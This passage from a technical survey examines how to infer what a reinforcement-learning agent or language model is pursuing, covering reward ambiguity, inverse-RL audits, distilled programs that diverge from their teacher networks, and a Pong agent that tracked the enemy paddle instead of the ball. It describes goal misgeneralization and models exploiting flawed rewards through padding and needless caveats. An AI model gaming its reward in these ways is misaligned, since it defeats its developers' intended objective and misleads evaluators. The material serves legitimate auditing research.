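$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

The result is the only reward for which π is the best policy and v is its value function. v is free because there are more unknown rewards than independent probabilities in the policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities because those in each state must sum to 1. In the three-square game, there are four unknown rewards and two independent probabilities. The two missing numbers correspond to Φ(A) and Φ(B).

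The underlying difficulty is that an action reflects both its immediate reward and the value of where it leads. Cao and colleagues separate the two by observing a pair of agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics. Their theorem requires the two settings to be *value-distinguishing*, meaning that the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

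holds for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant. (The tildes mark the second setting.) This is usually true if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, or show that no single reward fits both.

The benefit of changing the dynamics depends on which variables the reward can depend on. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Cao and colleagues assume the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping remains undetectable under every change of dynamics, because the shaping terms cancel along any sequence of states. Even observing an agent in every possible environment with the same discount factor would then leave Φ undetermined.

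In practice, the theorem is hard to apply to a trained network, because it concerns agents that find the best policy for each setting, and a network with fixed weights keeps applying the policy it has. Suppose someone swaps the left and right controls in the three-square game. An agent that re-optimised would press the opposite button and still reach the coin. A fixed network that had never been trained with swapped controls would press the same button as before and stay in A. An observer who assumed it was still acting optimally would conclude that its goal was to stay in A. Changing the discount factor requires retraining, which produces a different network that may have a different goal. An extracted program has the same limitation, since a rule such as "if column < 3: right" contains no reward to re-optimise.

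Even when agents adapt, the two settings must differ enough to recover the reward reliably. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly degenerate, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### When the agent may be bad at pursuing its goal

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how well the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They had humans in mind, but their argument applies to any policy. They describe an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly must find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

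Suppose that π is the coin rule from the small board. The natural explanation is a competent planner with a reward for coins, but these pairs produce exactly the same moves:

- a planner that follows the coin rule whatever its reward is, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each move the coin rule prescribes;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each of those moves;
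- a planner that does as badly as possible by its reward, with a reward that penalises reaching coins.

More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows every move. Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by measuring a pair's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that produces π contains the information needed to write π down. Given π, the first three pairs on the list take only a little more code, so their programs are always close to the shortest possible. The last pair negates both parts of the natural one, which also adds very little code.

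Extracting a readable program does not break the tie between objectives that fit the same actions. If the coin rule takes a few lines to write, the objective "a reward of 1 for obeying these lines" takes only slightly more. In a talk about the argument, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as an example of the explanations that simplicity tends to favour.

One part of the argument is a conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is substantially longer than the shortest ones. The support for it is informal. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes.

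In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer objected that this part of the submitted draft assumed the complexity of the reasonable explanation without justifying it. The reviewer also said the results depended on a constant that might be large, in which case being among the simplest pairs would mean little. The authors' response convinced the reviewer on the assumption, and the reviewer raised the score. The final version argues the point differently.

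Another reply is that a reasonable explanation, even a long one, can be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if it describes what actually produced it. The argument also seems to imply that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. One could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, and this would be nearly as short as the best physical theory.

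This is a good reply to the conjecture but a weak one to the negated pair, where simplicity favors one side only slightly, by a couple of minus signs. The comparison with physics is also less reassuring than it looks. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, discusses two theories that make identical predictions and points out that it makes no practical difference which one we use for prediction. But whether an agent wants coins or hates them does matter if someone is about to build a second, more competent agent with the same reward.

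Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or as approximately rational behaviour. One natural assumption about a trained policy is that it is probably good at something, because training selects for competence. Langosco and colleagues rely on this assumption when they define goal misgeneralization by whether an agent with some reward would have produced the trajectory. The assumption rules out an agent that hates coins but collects them through incompetence. This seems reasonable, though no amount of behaviour could confirm it.

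One could also try to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explored this by learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, the study found significant practical difficulties. They add that no model of human planning will ever be entirely accurate, so it is important to know how much a small error in the planner distorts the inferred reward.

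### Two views of what a goal is

Whether these ambiguities matter depends partly on what a goal is. On the behavioural view, which follows Dennett's intentional stance, a goal is a summary of behaviour, justified by how well it predicts what a system will do. If a competent coin-seeker and a perverse coin-hater would make the same moves in all circumstances, they are two descriptions of one system. We use the first because it is more convenient, and no hidden fact would make the second one true. On this view, a program that acts like its teacher everywhere has the same goal. The view has the practical advantage of applying to systems whose workings nobody understands. It also fits the fact that a system affects the world only through what it does.

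On the representational view, a goal is something inside the system that stands for a target and helps cause its actions. A lookup table that copies the coin rule's moves contains no target, so it does not have the coin rule's goal. Supporters of this view can point out that nobody observes every environment, so any claim about untested cases needs a reason to expect the observed pattern to continue. An internal cause would be such a reason. Two systems that act alike may also respond differently to the same modification, as the coin rule and the table would if someone tried to give them a new target.

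A defender of the behavioural view can answer that editing and retraining are circumstances too. If "everywhere" includes them, the table and the coin rule no longer behave alike, and the defender can also treat them as different. The two sides would then agree on nearly all the tests and disagree mainly about what the results mean. But when researchers say a program matches its teacher, they are talking about actions in an environment, and almost never about what happens after someone alters the weights.

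Behavioural equivalence is therefore enough for replacing the network with the program or predicting what the unmodified network will do, but it doesn't support a claim that the network represents the coin, or a prediction about what changing that representation would do. Examining the network's internals does not always give one clear answer either, since the CoinRun agent's actor and critic pointed to different goals.

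### Inferring the reward directly

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour instead of producing a program. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward is usually a shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy is, so it should carry over better to new environments. But a reward predicts actions only with a planner, which the researcher has to assume. A program predicts actions without one, and anyone can check it against the original policy state by state.

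Neither method makes up for missing data. If the coin is always in the top-right corner, program extraction can return the corner rule or the coin rule. Inverse reinforcement learning can return a reward for corners or for coins, and a shaped version of either one. Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage for audits because it can express these alternatives as a range of candidate rewards, whereas an extracted program contains only one rule.

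Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use this advantage on language models. They took base models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters and trained each one to be less toxic, using the score of a toxicity classifier as the reward. The audit then tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts, with one continuation of a prompt from the trained model and one from the base model. It assumes that the reward of a text o is a weighted sum of fixed features,

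$$R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o)$$

and that the probability of preferring the trained model's text rises smoothly with the difference in reward. Instead of a single set of weights θ, the method estimates a probability distribution over them. It processes the data in five rounds, and the distribution from each round becomes the starting point for the next.

On the toxicity task, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's text in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Bou and colleagues then trained the smaller base model again, with the inferred reward in place of the classifier. Toxicity fell about as much with each of the rewards from rounds two to five as with the real classifier. The reward from round one produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

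That failure shows that ambiguity can cause problems in practice. A single round of inference ordered pairs slightly more accurately than five rounds did (76.0% against 75.2%), so accuracy did not distinguish the usable reward from the unusable one. The distribution over weights did, because it was far narrower after five rounds. But a narrow distribution shows only that few weighted sums of these features still fit the data. It would narrow with more data even if the true reward were not a weighted sum. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum is restrictive for complex behaviour and that weak features can hide the structure of a task.

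The paper also reports a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data, as evidence that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs. Some of this correlation follows from the model's form, because when a reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance and the distance are both roughly sums of squared features. A better test inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. The uncertainty measure distinguished the affected texts from clean ones fairly well, scoring 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

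Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network of 98 million parameters. They need only samples from the model before and after training, which they write as π₀ and π_E. They assume that training raised the probability of each response τ to a prompt x according to its reward:

$$\pi_E(\tau\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,\tau)/\beta\big)$$

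Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1, and β reflects how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. The reward network receives one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to score the trained model's response highest. Z(x) cancels in this comparison, so it need not be computed.

In tests with five known reward models, the recovered reward ranked responses much as the real one did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreement on 84% to 88% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality.

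The method then breaks the reward into parts that people can read. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, to turn the score into a sum of feature contributions. Beigi and colleagues applied it to models that exploited flaws in their reward, for example by writing long answers, and found 22 suspicious features, in groups such as padding, restatement and unnecessary caveats. In a separate synthetic test, penalising suspicious features cut the gap between the flawed reward and the true one from 1.86 to 0.41. Finding suspicious features requires about 100 to 500 examples already labelled as exploitation, so the method is poorly suited to discovering kinds of exploitation nobody has thought of.

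The remaining ambiguity is that any function of the prompt can be added to the reward without effect, because it changes the scores of all responses to that prompt equally. An auditor can therefore tell which of two answers to one question the training favoured, but not whether it favoured a good answer to one question over a good answer to another. Potential shaping reduces to this form because both audits treat a whole response as a single action with no later states. The full ambiguity of potential shaping would return for a model that acts over many steps.

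A deeper limitation comes from the assumed planner. Rearranging the formula gives

$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so for any two models that can produce the same responses, there is a reward that explains the difference between them, whether or not the second model is pursuing anything. It closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, whose reward is simply for doing what the policy does. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can produce the same policy, and aim for one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour instead of the exact reward used in training.

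Both audits are nevertheless validated by comparison with the training reward. This test makes sense when training has worked as intended. But if a model has learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agents did, a correct audit should disagree with the training reward, and a high correlation would suggest that the audit had missed the problem.

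## How programs and their teachers diverge on unfamiliar states

A program that matched its teacher in every environment would share the teacher's behavioural objective. But extractors compare the two mostly on states from familiar environments. In unfamiliar environments, the program and teacher can behave differently, and the program may do worse or better than the teacher.

### Brackets in new patterns

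The closest controlled test used small language models rather than policies. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to complete strings of brackets. They then simplified one part of each network and compared the simplified version with the original. The simplified version is like an extracted program because people study it to understand the original.

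The strings contain 20 types of bracket, and each closing bracket has to match the most recent one that is still open. After `( [ ]`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`. The networks learned from 200,000 strings with brackets nested at most ten deep. Friedman and colleagues tested them on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, in three sets of new strings:

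- strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, with other bracket types filled in;
- strings with new patterns, nested no deeper than before;
- strings with deeper nesting than in training.

The original networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

Each network had two layers. The first seems to work out how deeply nested each position is, and the second looks back for the latest unmatched bracket at the same depth. To do so, the second layer computes a vector called a *query* for the current position and a vector called a *key* for each earlier position. It gives most of its attention to the positions whose keys fit the query best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer in three ways:

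1. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most. The simplified network keeps the first few directions and drops the rest.
2. Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
3. One-hot attention gives all the attention to the best-fitting position, whereas the original spreads some of it over others.

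SVD and clustering need data, and the researchers fitted them to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs none.

A network reduced to four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the reduced network often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who checked only familiar patterns would have concluded that four directions captured what the network was doing, and would have wrongly predicted that the original would often fail on new ones.

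When the reduced networks made errors, they tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. This suggests that they had kept track of whether the depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth, which was usually enough for familiar strings. At depths of 11 and 12, a version with eight directions failed in some cases that the original network got right. The original may use extra directions for deep nesting, and these would hardly vary in shallow strings, so SVD would drop them. For much the same reason, masking can remove a coin from an extracted program if the coin never moves.

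One-hot attention copied the original faithfully on both familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it diverged in the opposite direction and was slightly more accurate than the original. Much of the gain came where the original had given the correct bracket the most attention but had also attended to others. A simplification that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore still differ from it on another.

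Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplifications to more varied strings would close some of the gaps. It might not close all of them, because a feature can matter a lot for unusual inputs but account for little of the variation between vectors.

They repeated the SVD test on larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions nested at most three deep. When they simplified one attention head at a time, agreement with the original network was consistently lower in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives hints about which bracket comes next.

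The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which the nearby text largely determines, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy earlier words, cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. An average over all characters would understate failures like this.

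These networks were small, and the method edits a network's internals, whereas distillation fits a separate program to the network's outputs, so the gaps may differ in size for extracted policies. The cause is probably the same, because fitting familiar data does not require preserving a distinction that makes no difference on those data.

### Tests on policies

Equally direct tests on extracted policies seem to be rare, even in recent work. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, compared their trees with the teachers only on the task the teachers had trained on, as did Al-Tamari and Kadour.

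*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) compared teachers and students in new environments, though it compared their returns and its students were neural networks. In Four Rooms, a small grid world, the teacher scored 0.92 in the environments it had trained on and 0.74 in new ones. It was distilled into groups of ten networks, and each group's outputs were averaged. The groups also scored 0.92 in the training environments, but the best of them did significantly better than the teacher in new ones. These students did not have to fit into a readable language, so distillation alone, without a representation gap, was enough to produce a policy that scored the same as its teacher in familiar environments and differently in new ones.

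### Programs that finished where networks crashed

Many papers present such differences as an advantage of programs. The best-known evidence comes from the car-racing simulator TORCS. Verma and colleagues trained networks on two tracks, extracted a program for each track with the imitation-guided search described earlier, and raced the networks and programs on four new tracks. The networks had been faster on the training tracks, but they crashed on all four new ones after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the programs finished every race.

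This bears on fidelity only if the programs had imitated the same networks that crashed, which they almost certainly had. The 2018 paper uses the same name, "the DRL agent", for the network that supplies the programs' training data and the one that races against them. A follow-up paper by Verma and colleagues also points to this link, reporting that programs extracted from fixed networks crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the networks did on each of five training tracks, with shares ranging from 24% to 92%. If a network had failed to learn its own track, its program evidently failed too.

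The programs in the 2018 paper did not closely copy the networks even on the training tracks. The program's steering varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 compared with the network's 0.60 on the easier track, and 0.25 compared with 0.90 on the harder one. The program and the network also depended on their sensors differently. When Verma and colleagues blocked readings from the two sensors that the programs rely on, with a probability of 50%, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track and the program after 1,976.

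Other well-known comparisons do not involve a teacher in this sense:

| Experiment | Where the program came from | Was the rival network its teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| TORCS, 2018 | Imitation of a trained network | Almost certainly |
| TORCS, 2019 (PROPEL) | Improvement of a hand-written controller | No |
| Karel | Search guided by reward | No |
| Parking | Imitation of a non-neural planner | No |

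In the 2019 experiment, Verma and colleagues tested 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track. PROPEL's programs usually finished in ten of them and the networks in two. In five of the eight pairings where only the programs usually finished, the network mostly crashed even on its training track, so its failure on another track is unsurprising.

### Beating the teacher as a form of infidelity

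If a program finishes a track where its teacher network crashes, the program must have acted differently before the crash, unless randomness in the simulator explains the different outcomes. The program then does not accurately describe the network on that track, and anyone who used it to predict the network's driving would have wrongly expected the network to finish.

A program may still capture what its teacher is *trying* to do even when the two behave differently, just as a grammar can describe a language better than a recording of someone who makes slips. One-hot attention gives this some support, because it improved on the original by doing more cleanly what the original already did. It is also plausible that in TORCS the network and the program were both trying to follow the track at speed, and the program was better at it. A crash is a failure of competence, so under the definition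 of goal misgeneralization given earlier, it isn't evidence of a different goal.

But a program can also beat its teacher by pursuing a different goal, as a coin-seeking program extracted from the CoinRun agent would. The higher return looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether the teacher breaks down when it fails or competently pursues something else.

Researchers' explanations for such improvements also vary in how worrying they are. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports students that outperformed a network trained to switch connections in a power grid, and offers three possible explanations. The first, which is fairly harmless, is that the network was only partly trained and sometimes chose at random among similar actions, while the students always took their top choice. The second is that the training data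 left out most calm states, so the students concentrated on the decisions that mattered. The third is that the tree-based students used the grid's switch settings, whereas the network relied on how heavily loaded the lines were. If the third explanation is right, the students may respond to different information from their teacher, and studying them would mislead a reader about what the network uses.

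Distilled programs sometimes do better than their teachers and sometimes do worse. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a distilled tree landed a spacecraft much better than its teacher did, possibly because the teacher had overfitted. Trees for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, did much worse than their teachers, probably because the trees were too small.

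### Slower driving and fewer inputs

Rajabpour and colleagues doubt that readable code was what made the programs generalise. They suspected that the racing programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly. To test this, they retrained the networks with a more cautious reward. At each moment, the reward is

$$\beta V_x\cos\theta - |V_x\sin\theta| - V_x|d|$$

where V_x is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5. For a car that points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to V_x(β − |d|), so extra speed pays only while the car is within β of the centre line. Halving β halves that distance.

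The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column shows what share of the cautious networks that learned to complete the training track also finished the new one.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
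| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

The result shows that networks can transfer between these tracks and that the reward strongly affects whether they do, but it does not show that the two kinds of policy are equal. Only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the 100% figures come from four networks. Speed also does not fully explain which policies transfer. The programs drove faster than the cautious networks on G-Track-1, yet all three programs transferred to both new tracks, while about a quarter to a third of the cautious networks did not.

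Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the programs' caution to weaker optimisation. They conjecture that if the search found programs that earned more reward on the training tracks, those programs would also crash on new tracks. If they are right, extraction changed the apparent objective as a side effect. The teacher was trained with a reward that strongly favoured speed, but on Aalborg its program drove more like a network trained with the cautious reward. Someone who inferred a reward from the program's driving there might well get a β closer to 0.5 than to the 1 used to train the teacher.

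The Karel results depend more on what each policy can observe. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for programs that solved tasks on small grids, then ran them on 100 by 100 grids. On two tasks, climbing a staircase and escaping a maze, the programs kept a perfect score of 1.00. A recurrent network with the same local checks as the programs (such as whether the way ahead is clear) fell from 1.00 to 0.04 on the maze. A network that saw the whole grid scored zero on both large tasks, but it had to be retrained on the large grids, so it failed to learn there rather than failing to transfer. A decision tree that VIPER extracted from a neural teacher fell from 0.69 to 0.10 on the maze, so a readable form did not guarantee generalisation.

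Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network its own last action as an input, in addition to the local checks. The last action matters because the cells around an agent can look the same whether it is going up or down the stairs.

| Task | Programs, small grid | Programs, 100 × 100 | Simple network, small grid | Simple network, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
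| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network matched or beat the programs on every task. It had few inputs, so it had less chance to learn accidental correlations. A policy that receives only neighbouring cells as input may learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

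If a teacher sees the whole grid and the program extracted from it sees only neighbouring cells, the program may generalise better because it can't use the cues that mislead the teacher. The improvement would then come from the designer's choice of features, and studying the program would reveal little about why the teacher fails.

Programs kept some advantage in a parking task, where a car has to leave a space that is tighter in the test than in training. Two of 30 state-machine programs solved all 100 starting positions in both training and the test. Six of 15 networks solved all the training positions, but none solved all the test ones. On average, though, the programs succeeded in 16% of test positions and the networks in 18%, so neither was reliable.

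### Which states to distil on

The choice of states affects how far a student departs from its teacher. DAgger covers the states that the teacher and the student reach in the environments used for extraction. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to distil an agent into a decision tree, then derives explanations of the agent from the tree. If the tree stops matching the agent in a new environment, the explanations will be wrong there too.

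Weltevrede and colleagues measured how much the states in the distillation data affect a policy's performance in unfamiliar states. In one task, a robot arm has to bring its hand to a target. They distilled policies from data with the arm's shoulder at two, four or eight positions on a circle around the target, then tested them with the shoulder anywhere on that circle. The training scores were almost identical, at 1.16 to 1.17, so they gave no indication of the gap in test scores, which were 0.39 with two positions, 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight.

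They also prove a bound for environments that are symmetrical in this way:

$$J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{student}} \le K\left(\kappa\,C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Here J is the expected return in the test environments, and J_best is the return of the best possible policy. N is the number of distilled networks whose outputs are averaged, κ measures how incompletely the training environments cover the symmetry, and K, C₁ and C₂ are constants. More networks and better coverage both tighten the bound. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in training, but the teacher can be "arbitrarily bad anywhere else".

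That last allowance matters for anyone who wants an explanation of the teacher, because the bound limits how far the student falls short of the *best* policy and doesn't depend on the teacher's behaviour in the test environments. If the teacher performs badly there, a student that meets a tight bound must be a poor copy of it.

In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues found that students trained on more varied states did better than those trained on the teacher's own trajectories. One varied dataset came from starting the teacher in unusual places that an exploring agent had reached. Another was half the teacher's trajectories and half the explorer's. This mixed set worked when the students learned from the teacher's action probabilities in each state, but did much worse when they copied the recorded actions, since half of those were the explorer's. For extraction, then, the states can come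 from any source as long as the teacher labels them.

All these states still came from the training environments, so in CoinRun even an exploring agent would never come across a misplaced coin.

There is also an argument against using states too far from the teacher's usual path. In a simple navigation task, *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that a teacher's guidance was reliable near that path and became noisier farther away. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) similarly found that language-model teachers reached a correct answer less often when they had to continue longer passages of a student's text.

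The teacher's bad actions on unfamiliar states are a problem when training a capable student, but a program meant to describe the teacher should reproduce them. They are still weak evidence of its goal, because erratic behaviour fits many goals equally badly. The most useful states for identifying the goal are those where the teacher still acts competently and the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

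### Searching for levels that separate goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a method that can find such states. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

During training, an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent is ignoring the intended goal, these will include levels where doing so lowers the expected return under that goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best such return on any mixture of the available levels.

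They used the search to train agents, but it could also choose levels for extraction. Suppose the teacher on the small board follows the corner rule. This is its regret from the bottom-left square for each position of the coin:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Middle | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Bottom | (start) | 0 | 0 |

The search would put the coin directly above the start, and the teacher would walk away from it. If the data included that level, plain DAgger could distinguish the two rules, but VIPER's weights would still exclude the level, as explained earlier.

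If the teacher follows the coin rule instead, its regret is zero wherever the coin is, so a search for levels where the teacher has high regret finds none to add. The extracted program could still follow the corner rule. Searching for levels where the program has high regret would reveal this, so an extractor should run both searches. If neither policy's regret exceeds ε in any level, their returns differ by at most ε in every level. If both have high regret in some level, someone still has to compare their moves and check whether the teacher pursued a different goal or got stuck.

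Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where the cheese is usually in the corner. All of the regret-based methods they tried produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, whereas standard training needed about 10%. A method that only replays earlier levels can't help if the cheese was in the corner in all of them. A method that also edits levels prevented misgeneralization even then, as long as its edits could move the cheese.

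Estimating regret is harder, because it requires the best possible return in each level. One estimate uses the highest return that any agent has achieved there so far. In Keys and Chests, the level-editing method did worse than standard training when it used this estimate, because agents rarely earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests. The method succeeded at every nonzero share of goal-separating levels tested, down to 0.001%, when the best return was calculated exactly.

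An extractor would also need both a reward for the intended goal and an editor that can change the right feature. The list of masked features is an obvious place to start.

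## Pong: extracted rules that exposed a wrong objective

Searching for levels that separate two goals is easier when someone already suspects which feature matters. Extracted rules can suggest that feature, and the clearest example comes from Pong. Delfosse and colleagues distilled a Pong player into a decision tree and noticed that its rules made little use of the ball. They then altered the game and found that ordinary, undistilled neural players had a similar weakness.

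In Atari's Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down the right side of the screen, and a computer-controlled enemy does the same on the left. A player wins a point when the other misses the ball, and the game ends when one side reaches 21 points. The score is the agent's points minus the enemy's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

### From the screen to a tree

The distilled players were SCoBots, the agents described earlier that play from a list of named objects and the relations between them. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units learned to play from these values, without pixel input, over 20 million frames, and VIPER then distilled it into a decision tree.

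For any moment in a game, a reader can trace the path through the tree to see which tests led to the action. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steered right because the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally, which is a sensible reason. The path that Delfosse and colleagues print for Pong instead depends on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and they conclude that the agent was "largely ignoring the ball's position".

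This works because the game moves the enemy's paddle towards the ball's height with only a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between them was 99.6%, and the rank correlation was 99.5%. An agent that keeps level with the enemy is therefore almost always level with the ball, so it earns nearly the same training reward as an agent that follows the ball.

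Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the enemy's paddle a more reliable guide. Flicker would matter most to a network that plays from pixels. The SCoBots in these experiments got object positions from the game's memory, so flicker is a less obvious explanation for the tree's rules.

### Hiding and freezing the enemy

The researchers tested their suspicion in two altered versions of Pong. In one, the enemy is invisible but still plays. In the other, the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball, so its height no longer tracks the ball's while the ball travels towards the agent. Neither change should hinder a player who watches the ball, and the frozen enemy should be easier to beat.

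When the enemy was hidden, the scores of both the trees and the pixel-based networks fell to the level of random play. Pixel-based networks trained with a different algorithm, DQN, did about as badly. Networks that had beaten the enemy comfortably in the ordinary game could no longer return the ball.

Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, had not revealed this. The maps for the pixel-based networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a player that follows the ball and tries to send it past the enemy. They correctly showed that the enemy's paddle affected the decisions, but they did not show how the networks used each object, and it was natural to assume that they used it sensibly. A rule that compares the heights of the two paddles is much harder to misread in this way.

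To repair the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects and retrained them. The new agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the old ones, and could also play with the enemy hidden. They won points with steep shots that were hard for the enemy to reach. The agents therefore did not need the enemy's position to score highly. The researchers also trained agents with an extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, and these agents did not rely on the enemy either.

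Both repairs involve retraining, so they produce a new network and a new tree and leave the old network unchanged. Removing the enemy is easy only because the inputs have names. If the network played from pixels, someone would have to erase the enemy from every frame.

### What the altered games established

The rules were a direct finding about the tree, but only a hypothesis about the pixel-based networks, because those networks had different inputs and came from separate training runs. The altered games then tested the hypothesis. The test would have been just as good if the idea had come from a lucky guess, so its success doesn't depend on the tree having been a faithful copy. It does show that readable rules can suggest a good experiment that importance maps had not prompted. Pong has only three moving objects, so an evaluator could have hidden each one in turn instead, but this would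 be much more laborious in a game like Seaquest, where the object list has 172 features.

It is less clear whether the teacher also relied on the enemy. In ordinary Pong, a tree that follows the enemy and a teacher that follows the ball would choose the same move nearly all the time. When two features are almost interchangeable, a tiny difference in the sample may determine which one a tree-fitting procedure picks. Distillation could therefore have introduced or exaggerated the tree's reliance on the enemy.

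The altered games could settle this, because the two rules call for different moves there. But when Delfosse and colleagues discuss those games, they compare the trees with the pixel-based networks, not with the object-based networks that taught them. They also report scores rather than how often the tree and its teacher choose the same action. A better check would be to run the tree in the frozen-enemy game, record the move its teacher would make in each state, and count the disagreements.

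The hidden-enemy result for the pixel-based networks has another possible explanation. Their training never included a screen without a left-hand paddle, and an unfamiliar image can disrupt a network's play whatever the network is pursuing. Freezing the enemy is a better test because each frame still looks like Pong, and only the relation between the enemy and the ball is unusual.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the frozen version. A network trained with the standard algorithm PPO fell from 18 to −15, and one trained with DQN fell from 19 to −15. Random play scores about −20.6, so these networks kept a little of their skill. A network trained with IMPALA, a method for training on many machines at once, fell only from 9 to 6. Reliance on the enemy is therefore common in Pong networks but not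 inevitable, which is another reason to be careful about applying one agent's rules to another.

### Editing the rules by hand

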